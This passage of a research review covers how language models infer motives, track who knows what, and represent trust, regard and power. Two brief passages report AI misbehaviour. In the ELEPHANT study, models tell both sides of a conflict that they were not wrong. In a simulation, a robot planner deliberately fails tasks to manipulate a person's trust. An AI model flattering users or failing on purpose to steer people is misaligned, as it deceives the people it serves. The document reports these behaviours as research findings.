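The reader in the negotiation audit saw everything both sides wrote. But when a user asks an assistant for advice about a colleague, the assistant usually has only the user's account, which may leave out important details or describe a well-meant offer of help as an attack.

In November 2026, Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* presented a framework that recreates this situation with simulated people. One agent has a hidden motive and interacts with several others, including one that represents the user. The user's agent then describes the events to the assistant, which has to infer the motive from that account. The researchers assigned the motive, so they can check the answer. The framework comes with more than 20,000 examples, and the researchers used it on 12 models, according to *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026)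 by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. The researchers can make the simulated user more confident or more insecure to see how a biased account affects the assistant. They can also let the assistant observe the events directly, which helps separate errors caused by gaps in the user's account from the assistant's own errors.

The assigned motive gives the test a clear answer but also simplifies the problem. A real colleague may want both to help and to look good in front of the manager, and may not know which matters more.

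An assistant in this position also has to consider why the user is telling the story. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models take such motives into account, as a buyer does when discounting a salesperson's praise. Some evidence suggests that models accept whichever side they hear. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented moral conflicts from both points of view, and in 48 per cent of cases the models told each party that they were not in the wrong.

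The models may have judged the absent person correctly and recognised the user's fault, but still given an agreeable answer. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation, that models misread the user's motive. They hypothesise that models underestimate how often people want information when they ask whether they were wrong, and so offer reassurance instead.

Outside simulations, motives can be hard to verify even afterwards. FutureSearch examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The two main failures in strategic reasoning were missing politicians' unstated motives and taking their statements too literally. In one case, the agent read that the US transport department was processing road-safety grants at about a tenth of its former speed, and gave a 25 per cent chance that the department would announce them by the end of the year. FutureSearch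 argues that the department had a reason to hold the grants back and release them in a single announcement under Trump's name. The motive is plausible, but FutureSearch identified it in hindsight. A sample of the worst forecasts also cannot show how often the agent makes this mistake.

### Projection, lost knowledge and failure to learn

These tests reveal several failures that need different remedies. One is projection, which appears in both the word game and the negotiation audit. When neither player in the word game knew the other's profession, the players' most common mistake was to choose the word related to their own. Some projection is reasonable towards a stranger, as Cuzzolin argues, but the model in the audit let its own interests affect its answer even though it had a full transcript. Li and colleagues suggest making a model write down a hypothesis about its partner before it sees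 its own payoffs, though they have not tested this.

A model can also lose track of who saw or heard what. In the word game, the player who knew both professions often failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When only one player had this information, the models made more mistakes about the other player's knowledge than about their own. In the simulated house, Juneja and colleagues traced 93 per cent of the failures they sampled to problems such as withholding information a partner needed, sending pointless messages and ignoring what a partner could not do. An explicit record of each agent's knowledge might help with these errors, but it would not be enough on its own. In many of the failed word games, the models had tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

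Finally, a model may fail to learn about a particular person over time. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested this with social prediction games, in which models predicted the choices of players with different motives. The best models were almost as accurate as people, but their accuracy did not improve over repeated rounds because they did not pick up the patterns in each player's choices. People used the players' motives to guide their predictions.

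The study then used an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to follow a rule and the other decides whether to check. People could apply what they had learned about a player to this new setting, but the models could not. The models' near-human accuracy in the first kind of game may therefore come from knowing how people usually behave, which would help little with someone unusual. Most of the other tests in this section could not detect this weakness, because they never require a model to deal with the same person twice.

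## Does writing out the social state improve predictions?

When a model loses track of who saw or heard what, an obvious remedy is to make it write this down before it answers. A system called S3AP turns a story into a step-by-step record of what each character observes, thinks and does. A later system, MENTIS, also simulates the results of each possible action. Both raise test scores, often by a lot. There is much weaker evidence that a model needs such a record, or that the higher scores mean better predictions of real people.

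### From a story to a record

Zhou and colleagues define a social world model as having an action term and an update term, and they designed S3AP to represent the social state that both terms use. A language model, called the parser, divides a story into steps. For each step, it fills in the state of the scene, what each character observes (including private thoughts and feelings) and what each character does.

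In one example, Mia has told her daughter Isla not to play video games. Isla plays in the hall anyway, while Chloe does her homework in the study room. Mia comes to clean the hall, sees Isla playing and leaves. The record of that step includes the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Mia is in the hall, which is very messy |
| Isla observes | Same as the state |
| Mia's mental state | Very disappointed about Isla |
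| Isla's action | None |
| Mia's action | Leaves the hall |

The tag "same as the state" gives a character full knowledge of the scene. If the parser also gave Chloe this tag, the record would wrongly show her witnessing what happened in the hall. The parser made this mistake in the persimmon story, where it gave Amelia the tag after she had left the garden.

The parser is not given the question, so the same record can be used for any question about the story. A second model receives the story, the record and the question. The largest average improvement was on FANToM, which tests models on conversations that people join and leave. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. OpenAI's o1 did this for 41.5 per cent of conversations with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in words before answering, and for 62.3 per cent with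 records written by o3. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, in which case o1 got 11 more right with the records.

Some of this gain came from using a newer model as the parser. When o1 wrote its own records, it reached only 52.8 per cent. The parser's prompt also includes rules about who can perceive what in each test, for example that people who leave a FANToM conversation hear nothing until they rejoin it. The published question-answering prompt lacks these rules, so the rules may account for part of the improvement.

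These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date. A more lasting result may be that writing a good record and answering questions are partly separate abilities. On ParaToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, o3-mini scored only 81.7 per cent without records, yet the records it wrote raised o1's score from 83.5 to about 94 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than either model without records, at 89.3 per cent, but its records were the worst of five parsers' when GPT-5 compared them with 100 handmade ones. Good records also help little if the model using them cannot reason from them. With records from o3, Qwen3 models with 32 and 80 billion parameters gained 13 and 14 points, while two much smaller models gained one or two.

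The records did not help on every test. With o1 as the parser, o3's score fell from 95.5 to 94.7 per cent on ParaToMi and from 93 to 89 per cent on a test of higher-order beliefs, but rose from 54.7 to 69.8 per cent on FANToM. A weaker parser can make mistakes when recording a short story that the stronger model already follows. In a long conversation with many people coming and going, the benefit of the record seems to outweigh that risk.

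### Looking one step ahead

The same format can describe a situation that has not happened yet. In a method called Foresee and Act, an agent first drafts an action. A social world model, which is another language model, predicts the next state if the agent goes ahead, including what the other person would think. The agent then revises its draft. For example, an agent about to reject a trade might make a counter-offer instead if the model predicts that the other side would feel insulted. The agent gets a prediction for only one draft, and only one step ahead.

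Zhou and colleagues tested it on SOTOPIA, a platform where two characters with private goals talk to each other. In one scenario, they barter over a television and a laptop. On the harder scenarios, each agent had 100 conversations with GPT-4o and received a score from 0 to 10 for how well it achieved its goal. The forecasts improved scores by up to 18 per cent. The gain was larger when the characters' goals conflicted than when they shared a goal.

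Again, a model that was better at acting was not necessarily better at forecasting. GPT-4.1 was a much better agent than Llama 4 Maverick, scoring 6.01 against 4.52 without forecasts. But agents did no better with GPT-4.1's forecasts (6.34) than with Llama 4's (6.36). When Llama 4 was the agent, it sometimes did worse with a forecast than without one.

The 18 per cent figure may overstate the value of the forecasts. An agent using Foresee and Act has a chance to revise its action, but the reported baseline does not, so revising without a forecast might also have helped. The goal score also measures the outcome of a conversation, not whether the partner reacted as the social world model predicted.

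### MENTIS, stage by stage

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) describes MENTIS, a system that simulates the consequences of several actions and compares them. It works by prompting existing models, without additional training. It saves the output of each stage, so researchers can trace where a mistake began.

One of their test stories shows what the stages do. Amy wants to finish a watercolour tonight but has been out playing sports with Lisa. Lisa gets back first and drops her bulky sports bag on the chair at Amy's desk, where it hides the drawing board. She says she thought Amy was done painting for the day. Earlier that week, Lisa had told Amy to ask before moving her gear. The question is which of six actions Amy should take next. The correct answer is for Amy to say that the painting still needs work and ask Lisa to move the bag. The most tempting wrong answer is for Amy to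 move the bag herself while Lisa stands nearby.

The first stage, state parsing, records a physical state and a mental state. The physical state includes the bag on the chair, the hidden board, and the bottle and towel in Amy's hands. The mental state has fields for beliefs, attention, goals, intentions, emotions, norms, relationships and general atmosphere. In this example, it includes Amy's goal, Lisa's false belief that the painting can wait, and the rule about her gear.

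Next, MENTIS works out the situation from Amy's point of view. She has heard Lisa's remark, so she can infer what Lisa believes. She cannot see exactly where the board is, so its location should be recorded as "Unknown". A record that gives the location credits Amy with information from the story that she doesn't have, much like the tag that made Amelia a witness.

The third stage divides each option into a physical action and its social meaning. Moving the bag is a physical action, and what moving it without permission means to Lisa depends on her earlier request. MENTIS then predicts the physical and mental states that would follow each of the six options. The chair ends up clear whether Lisa or Amy moves the bag. But if Amy asks, she corrects Lisa's false belief and feels relieved, while if she moves the bag herself, she breaks the rule and damages the relationship.

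An evaluator scores each of the six predicted futures on whether the action fits the character's beliefs and goals, is physically possible and is socially appropriate. It can also veto anything unsafe or illegal. A fixed rule outside the language model then picks the option with the highest combined score.

### What the full system adds

Fei and Zhao tested MENTIS on Menti-Bench, their own set of 448 scenes, of which 320 are text, 100 use images and 28 are videos with sound. They ran eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The score is F1, averaged over the six option letters. For each letter, F1 combines how often the system is right when it chooses that letter with the share of scenes with that correct answer that it finds. The average is close to plain accuracy because the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the letters.

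| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Chain of thought | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six chains of thought | 77.9 |
| Free-text notes on the situation, then an answer | 80.3 |
| Structured physical and mental state, then an answer | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

The methods ranked in the same order for all eight models. Most of the improvement over a direct answer came before simulation was added. Reasoning in words added 11.3 points, and unstructured notes scored 5.7 points above that. Sorting the notes into fields added 2.3 points, and the rest of MENTIS added 5.3.

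Fei and Zhao also removed parts of the full system. The average fell by 12.1 points without the mental state and by 16.5 without the physical state. It fell by 6.4 when MENTIS predicted physical and mental changes independently. This last result supports their argument that the two should be modelled together because mental changes can depend on physical ones. For example, Lisa's reaction depends on who picks up the bag.

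The benefit was greatest in scenes about relations between people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the eight models, MENTIS scored 26.4 points higher than a direct answer on interpersonal decisions and 14.0 points higher on decisions about objects and resources.

### Parsing or transition?

The two projects disagree about what limits these systems. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 wrong answers on ParaToMi, with o1 as both the parser and the answering model. They attributed 79.7 per cent to errors in the record and 7.8 per cent to faulty reasoning from a correct record. They could not classify the rest. Fei and Zhao blame the transition, the step in which a model predicts the next state.

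The evidence comes from replacing one stage's output with a correct version written by people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system scored 90.7. Correct transitions raised this by 3.5 points, a correct initial state by 2.8, a correct point of view by 1.7 and correct action descriptions by 0.7.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The questions in ParaToMi are about what a character believes at the end of a story. If the record is right, it already contains the answer, and there is no future action to simulate. Menti-Bench stops the story before a decision and compares possible actions, so a predicted transition can be wrong. The two projects also use different names for similar mistakes. To write its record, the S3AP parser has to infer how each event changes what each character knows. Wrongly recording that Amelia saw the move is a parsing error in S3AP, but it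 could equally be called an error in updating her belief.

The method also affects the results, because replacing the output of a late stage can repair the effects of earlier mistakes. If MENTIS misses Lisa's rule in the initial state, it will probably also miss the damage from breaking it, and correcting the transition fixes that second error. The gains from correcting each stage therefore overlap. They add up to 8.7 points, but correcting all four stages at once gained only 6.3. A fairer measure of the transition is the gain from correcting it when the initial state is already correct, which was 2.3 points. By that measure, parsing matters slightly more than the transition.

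The 0.7-point gap between correcting the transition and correcting the state is small, about three of the 448 scenes, and Fei and Zhao report no significance test for it. The correct transitions also nearly give away the answer. In Amy's story, the human-written outcome of moving the bag already lists the broken rule and the harm to the friendship.

So the results are compatible. Parsing is the main problem when the question is what someone believes now, while forecasting an action's effects adds a second source of error about as large. Applying both methods to the same questions would give a clearer answer. Zhou and colleagues could measure how much their 100 handmade records improve accuracy, and Fei and Zhao could count how often each error type on their existing list appears among MENTIS's wrong answers.

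### Is the written state necessary?

Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting human decisions requires explicit mental modelling. Part of their argument is a short proof. Suppose two people are in identical physical scenes but would act differently because they believe different things. A model that represents only the physical scene must make the same prediction for both, so at least one prediction will be wrong.

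The proof shows that a model needs information about minds, but not that the information must be in written fields. A model that answers directly also receives Lisa's remark and her rule as input, and may represent them in its activations.

The results with parts of MENTIS removed don't settle this either. Its evaluator receives the written states but not the original story, so removing the mental state also removes the information it contained. MENTIS then scores 75.8, which is worse than a majority vote by models that read the story. Without the physical state, it scores 71.4, below ordinary chain of thought. These drops show how much MENTIS depends on its own records, which a system that reads the story directly doesn't need.

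The comparison with other methods is more relevant, but MENTIS also does more work per scene. It parses the scene, describes the actions, predicts 12 next states (a physical and a mental one for each option) and scores the results, while the vote uses six chains of thought. Fei and Zhao argue that more sampling cannot close the gap, but they tested only six samples and do not report how many tokens each method used. Voting is also a weak way to use extra computation, because it does not correct a mistake that a model makes most of the time. Asking a model to check its answer against each option would be a stronger competitor.

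Explicit structure outperformed the vote by 11.7 points with GPT-4.1 and by 7.1 points with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that explicit structure may help less as models improve.

The design of the benchmark probably favours MENTIS as well. Fei and Zhao adapted and wrote the scenes to fit the same sequence of state, observation, action and transition that MENTIS follows. The system chooses from six given options, so it never has to generate a person's possible actions itself. Even without the story, models scored almost twice the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing, because some options were more sensible than others.

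A larger problem is how the test defines a correct answer. The instructions ask for a character's most likely next action, but the example asks what Amy *should* do, and the documentation describes the right answer as the "uniquely defensible best action". A real person in Amy's position, tired and in a hurry, might well move the bag. A system that rewards socially appropriate actions will do well on such a test even if it cannot predict when people will behave badly. The high human score means that people agree on the best answer, which the researchers made more likely by revising ambiguous scenes. It doesn't measure how accurately people would predict Amy's behavior, because she is invented.

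Real data are easier to find for groups. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the prediction market Polymarket to track how collective beliefs shift after an event. The model's predictions can therefore be checked against something that happened, which is not possible with a fictional character whose behaviour the researchers decide.

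### An explicit system on other people's tests

One way to address the concern about home-made benchmarks is to use someone else's, as *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) does to test MMEA. MMEA is an explicit system that takes some of its ideas from a seventh-century Buddhist treatise on the mind. For each event, it usually keeps up to three interpretations that a person might have, with a probability for each. Under each interpretation, it scores 40 mental factors and predicts behaviour. Past events influence how the person interprets new ones and how the person feels, and the influence of important events fades more slowly.

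On DynToM, which tests understanding of how mental states change over a series of scenes, MMEA answered 96.5 per cent of 1,420 questions correctly, compared with 84.4 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best of four language models. The gap was much larger on questions about why a mental state had changed, where MMEA scored 97.5 per cent and Gemini 43.8. On RecToM, which asks what people in conversations about recommendations will do next, the gap was smaller, at 94.0 against 89.5 per cent, a difference of 18 questions out of 400.

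This is better evidence for explicit states than a test designed around the system would be, but MMEA relies on language models for every step, and Wang and Tong do not name the one they used. If it was stronger than Gemini-3.8-Flash, some of the improvement came from the model rather than the structure. They also give no comparison at equal cost.

Wang and Tong's other tests used their own scenarios. In one, the system had to predict a person's thoughts and actions over a series of events, and each predicted action was added to the history. MMEA was right 95.0 per cent of the time, and Gemini was right 73.8 per cent of the time. When they removed the parts that store how a person sees themselves and the world, MMEA fell to 62.0 per cent. As with MENTIS, the impaired pipeline did worse than a language model without one.

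### States that nobody writes down

A model can also learn to represent the social state as a list of unlabelled numbers. MIT Media Lab's *Interaction World Models* project argues that this suits live conversation better. In its example, a crisis counsellor suggests a more rational view of a problem, which may help a caller who is open to advice but make an upset, resistant one even more defensive. To choose well, an agent has to forecast several turns ahead for each of several strategies before the caller notices a pause.

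The project's model, Social-JEPA, turns the conversation so far into a vector and predicts the vectors for later turns instead of writing out the caller's reply. During training, a slowly changing copy of the network supplies the target vectors, so nobody has to label the caller's trust or resistance. The researchers tested it on LID-Bench, a controlled set of interactions with known hidden states. According to the project, Social-JEPA forecast these states 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurately as models that generate text, and ran more than 1,000 times as fast.

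The accompanying preprint, *Imagine, Don't Narrate*, by Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, looks at why the text models did badly. All three had learned internally how the interaction develops, but they lost 89 to 100 per cent of that information by the fifth step when they put their predictions into words.

This is a strong argument against forecasting trust by writing an imaginary reply and then judging how trusting it sounds. It applies less directly to S3AP or MENTIS, which can write "Lisa trusts Amy less" without composing what Lisa says. The text models also had only 117 to 350 million parameters, and a modern model may lose much less when it writes. The speed advantage of skipping the text is more likely to hold, since MENTIS needs many long outputs for a single decision.

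Models that learn to predict vectors can be hard to train on language. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) trained the same kind of model on 100,000 images and on 100,000 English sentences. The text version became unstable after 9,340 steps and then collapsed, meaning its vectors lost most of the differences between sentences. With some training schedules, it collapsed sooner. The study suggests that this happens because a text can continue in many ways, which makes the target hard to predict. Systems like Social-JEPA could have the same problem, but the study doesn't prove that they will, because it used ordinary sentences rather than conversations.

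Learned states have a clearer advantage when the evidence is not in words. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who gently pushes a robot's arm to make it stop. They also point out that most mental models update one element, such as a belief, and ignore how the change affects the others. Written fields do not prevent this, since an update can correct Lisa's belief about the painting and leave her mood unchanged.

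In *PSM-WM*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) learn a state from speech, sound and video together. They also offer a useful test for any state. If the state contains everything relevant from the past, also giving the predictor the full history should not improve the forecast. Their model did best on this test, but its forecasts were only 0.35 to 0.85 points better than the strongest competing world model's on three sets of social interactions. They did not compare their model with a written state.

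The same test would also be useful for written records. In S3AP, the answering model gets both the story and the record, so the record doesn't have to be complete. In MENTIS, the evaluator gets only the record, so it can't use anything the parser leaves out. Giving it the story too would show how much the record misses.

In *Human-Oriented World Model*, Hou, Mou and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that allows written variables, learned vectors or both. A system could keep a caller's stated wishes in words, where the caller can correct them, and use a vector for tone of voice. The framework also requires the system to compare each forecast with what the person did and revise its model of that person, which S3AP and MENTIS do not do. For instance, if a badminton player adapts to a faster exercise sooner than expected, the next forecast should take this into account. Hou and colleagues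 present the framework as a research agenda and have not yet tested it.

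## How can trust, power and other relationships be represented?

MENTIS keeps a field for relationships in its written state. The simplest entry is a label, such as "friends" or "manager and employee", but a label gives a model little to predict from. Knowing that Ben is Ana's manager doesn't tell us whether he trusts her with the client archive, cares about her workload or could replace her if she left, and each of these affects how he reacts when the shared folder disappears. Researchers have therefore tried representing more specific quantities, mainly trust, regard for another person's interests, and dependence.

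### What two sets of beliefs leave out

A complete record of what Ana and Ben each believe and want at a given moment would still leave out part of their relationship. Ben may be as confident in Ana after one good month as he would be after ten years, but a lapse by her will reduce his confidence much more after the month. He may also need her far more than she needs him. That imbalance depends partly on what other jobs and staff are available.

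Relationships also have terms that both sides recognise. Suppose Ana intends to restore the folder by Friday, and Ben expects her to. If she promised him, he has a claim on her when she misses the deadline. He has no such claim if he only overheard her plan, even though her intention and his expectation are the same in both cases.

*LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026) proposes separate structures for representing relationships and commitments. A relationship model records the asymmetries and mutual expectations between two agents, and a commitment store records obligations that someone has explicitly accepted and that persist across conversations. Both are kept outside the language model, which receives an up-to-date selection from them before each decision. Gürcan and Challenger would still build the agent around a description of its own persona, because they consider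 relationship records too cumbersome as a minimal starting point. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

### Trust as a running score

In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, expecting them to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They based trust on three judgements about the other person: ability, benevolence (wishing one well) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Ben trusts Ana in this sense if he lets her reorganise the client archive without a backup. If he makes a backup, he may think just as highly of her, but he is taking less risk.

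Many computer models keep only the expectation. The beta reputation formula estimates the probability that someone will keep their next promise from r promises kept and s broken:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

It follows from Bayes' rule if every level of reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. A stranger scores 0.5, and someone who has kept eight promises and broken two scores 9/12, or 0.75. Other records produce the same score but respond differently to bad news:

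| Record | Score | Score after one more broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kept, 0 broken | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 8 kept, 2 broken | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 80 kept, 26 broken | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Storing both counts instead of the score solves this problem, but the counts still ignore order. Someone who broke two promises and then kept eight has the same counts as someone who kept eight and then broke two, though the first seems to be improving and the second getting worse. A common remedy is to shrink the old counts a little with each new event. If they shrink by a fifth each time, the improving record scores 0.80 and the worsening one 0.57.

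That remedy suits an observer who wants to know how reliable Ana is now. It may be wrong for predicting how much Ben trusts her, because people can give early events more weight. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which early robot failures damaged trust far more than later ones.

The counts also leave out why someone broke a promise. If Ana missed two deadlines because she didn't know the software, training would help, and Ben could still trust her with a secret. Training wouldn't help if she missed them because something more interesting came up. A model that tracks ability, benevolence and integrity separately can make different forecasts for these two cases.

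### Trusted to do what?

A single trust score also doesn't show how trust varies by task. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied how trust in a robot carries over from one task to another. The 32 participants watched a real robot picking up objects and moving around a room, and a simulated car parking and driving in traffic. Each participant first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot to do three of them. They then watched the robot either succeed at two similar tasks or fail at both, and rated their trust in it for the original three again.

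Watching a task changed participants' trust most for tasks of the same type. After the household demonstrations, trust in another task of that type differed from trust in the observed task by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. After a success, trust also carried over better to easier tasks. In the driving experiment, the difference from the observed task was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

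Participants also completed a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their scores correlated strongly (0.93 to 0.94) with their trust in the robot to do tasks of the same type and difficulty as the demonstrations they had just watched, but much less strongly (0.5 to 0.6) with their trust in it to do tasks of the other type.

Soh and colleagues then replaced the single score with a function that takes a task description and returns a level of trust. One version updates this function by Bayes' rule, another is a neural network, and a hybrid adds a learned correction to the Bayesian update. The table gives average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, for either people or tasks left out of the training data.

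| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One score for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Bayesian, by task | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network, by task | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid, by task | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

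Updating trust at all accounts for most of the improvement over a constant prediction, and taking the task into account adds a smaller gain. Jiang and Wang count this study as one of only two in their audit that directly test a forecast of people's responses. But each participant saw only two demonstrations and reported trust in tasks where little was at stake.

The models measure similarity between tasks using the words that describe them, which can produce poor predictions. After a robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, a model sensibly predicted less trust in the robot's ability to pick up a banana (0.61) than to go to the table (0.86), but it also predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to navigate to the moon.

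### Planning with trust as a hidden variable

Chen and colleagues represent trust in a POMDP, so that a robot can estimate a person's trust from their behaviour and consider how its own actions will change it. In their task, the robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reaches for each object, the person can let it continue or step in. The team earns 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely and loses 9 if the glass breaks. For the can, success earns 2 points and failure loses 4. For each bottle, success earns 1 point and failure loses none. If the person steps in, the team gets no points for that object.

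In the model, the more a person trusts the robot, the more likely they think it is to succeed, and they weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Letting the robot take the glass gains 3 if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails. If the person thinks it will succeed with probability b, the expected value is 3b − 9(1 − b), which is positive only if b exceeds 0.75. The threshold for the can is 0.67. Letting the robot take a bottle carries no possible loss, so the robot can earn trust with the bottles while trust is still low.

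The rules for how trust changes came from data on 222 online participants. A planner that used these rules had the robot take the bottles first and the glass last, while one that ignored trust had it start with the glass. Both planners were tested with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot, which always succeeded. When the robot planned around trust, people online stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can. Those working with the real robot stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass and never for the can. Human-robot teams also earned significantly more points when the robot planned around trust.

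The experiment supports the planner's order of actions more than its model of trust. Including trust improved the fit to people's choices only slightly, even though it added parameters, and average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. A fixed rule of moving the safest objects first would probably have done about as well.

In simulations, Chen and colleagues made the robot 90 per cent likely to drop the glass, reduced the reward for moving a bottle and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The planner tried the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person did not step in, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in to save the glass. This strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a planner that tried to maximise trust.

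The test had no human participants, and people might respond differently. The model assumes that trust depends on the robot's ability and that people don't expect it to deceive them. Someone who realised that the failures were deliberate would have reason to doubt the robot's integrity, which the model cannot represent. A robot that could speak could instead warn people about the glass.

### Regard for another person

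Trust concerns what Ben expects from Ana. How much she cares about his interests is a separate quantity, which a model can represent as a weight ρ on his reward:

Ana's reward = ρ · (Ben's expected reward) − (cost of Ana's action)

Ana's attitude towards Ben can be represented by ρ, the weight she gives his interests relative to her own. A positive weight makes her help him, and a negative one makes her hinder him. Suppose a shortcut to a moved folder would take Ana two minutes to create and save Ben ten. She will create it if 10ρ is greater than 2, so creating it suggests that ρ is above 0.2. If she doesn't create it, ρ may be lower, or she may not know that Ben needs the shortcut.

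Ullman and colleagues used this formula to infer helping and hindering by inverse planning. They showed 20 adults short clips of a large and a small figure in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one or move a boulder out of its way, and participants judged what it was trying to do. The model's judgements of whether it was helping or hindering correlated with people's at 0.73, compared with 0.44 for a model based on ten visual cues, such as distance and movement. The cue model also transferred poorly to new kinds of scenes. After training on scenes where no boulder moved, its correlation with people's judgements was 0.42 in scenes where one did.

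The planner's judgments differed from people's when the help was small. In one scene, the large figure pushed the small one a single step towards the flower. People saw this as help, but the planner did not classify it that way, because the small figure was almost there anyway and pushing it carried a penalty. The model also cannot explain why people help with goals they expect to fail.

In that experiment the weight is a fixed trait of each figure. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, make it depend on the relationship's history. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values an outcome as

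Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

The Reciprocator values its own payoff, Rᵢ, plus another agent's payoff, Rⱼ, weighted by Bᵢⱼ, the probability it assigns to agent j valuing others by the same rule. In one simple game, an agent can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3B to the Reciprocator, so it gives whenever B is above one third. B starts at 0.5, so the Reciprocator gives to a stranger and then adjusts B.

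If Alice keeps her money at the start, she is probably selfish, but if she keeps it after Bob refused to give, she may be either selfish or responding in kind. To tell which, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him. The agents avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by keeping one shared estimate based on everything both have observed, much like the public belief in Hanabi.

The Reciprocator was tested in simulated populations of ten agents, where successful types spread over generations. It competed with agents that were always selfish and agents that valued everyone equally, in games whose payoffs and number of options kept changing. It became the most common type when each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, it still beat the selfish agents when just under 30 per cent of actions were accidental. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, strategies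 such as tit-for-tat failed once errors exceeded 10 per cent.

It also did well when agents never met twice but could watch one another. However, selfish agents took over when agents misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of what they saw. The shared estimate assumes that everybody saw the same thing, which is no longer true after such errors.

The simulations contain no human data, and the formula implies odd behaviour in human relationships. The Reciprocator values only agents of its own type, so if it became certain that a partner was generous to everyone, however they behaved, B would fall to zero and it would stop giving to that partner. This would take time, because it learns to recognise such partners slowly. A person who followed the formula would take advantage of their kindest colleague, whereas many people would be grateful to that colleague.

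### Power as dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person. Somebody can dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so to say that they are powerful means little without saying over whom. The power of A over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

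Emerson illustrates this with children. A and B are each other's only playmates until C moves in and befriends A but not B. In the resulting chain, C–A–B, only A has a choice of partner, and A gradually comes to dominate B. For an invented measure of dependence, suppose playing with someone is worth 10 points and playing alone is worth 2. What a child would lose without a particular friend is then:

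| Situation | B's dependence on A | A's dependence on B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B know only each other | 8 | 8 |
| A can also play with C | 8 | 0 |
| B and C also become friends | 0 | 0 |
| B and C make A play with both or neither | 8 | 8 |

In the last row, B and C act as one partner and do not play with each other. Equal power can therefore mean that two people hardly need each other or that they need each other a great deal. To distinguish these cases, a model must represent how much each person depends on the other. The imbalance can also shrink if B loses interest in playing or A becomes keener on B's company. Adults often make the stronger person keener by giving them status, which is easy to give.

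Power is often invisible in everyday behaviour, because it shows only when one person demands something that the other would rather not do. The other person may also come to accept the demands, for example by deciding that they are reasonable, while remaining just as dependent. Suppose Ben manages Ana, and she has stopped objecting to his late requests. A model that infers power only from arguments might classify them as equals. A model that relies on the organisation chart can make the opposite mistake and overstate Ben's power. If Ana alone understands the client system and could easily find another job, Ben may depend on her more than she depends on him.

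Formal authority is power that the group supports within limits. In Emerson's example, a dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other staff back the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the staff would side with the lecturer.

*The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) instead divides power into types, such as reward power, and compares the changes each produces. Emerson argues that dependence covers most if not all of these types, but they can still add useful detail to a forecast. If Ana complies because Ben controls her bonus, she may stop when he loses his budget, but if she complies because he is usually right, losing the budget won't change her behavior.

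### Traces of status in language

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, looked for signs of power in small words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. People tend to echo one another's use of them without noticing. For each kind of word m, the researchers measured how much more often a reply contained it when the message being answered did:

echo = P(reply has m | message has m) − P(reply has m)

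They applied this to about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 between lawyers and Justices at the US Supreme Court. Editors echoed administrators more than they echoed other editors, and lawyers echoed Justices more than Justices echoed them. Lawyers also echoed more when speaking to Justices who went on to vote against their side than to those who voted for it. This result fits Emerson's account, because the Justices all have high status but a lawyer depends more on the ones who still need convincing.

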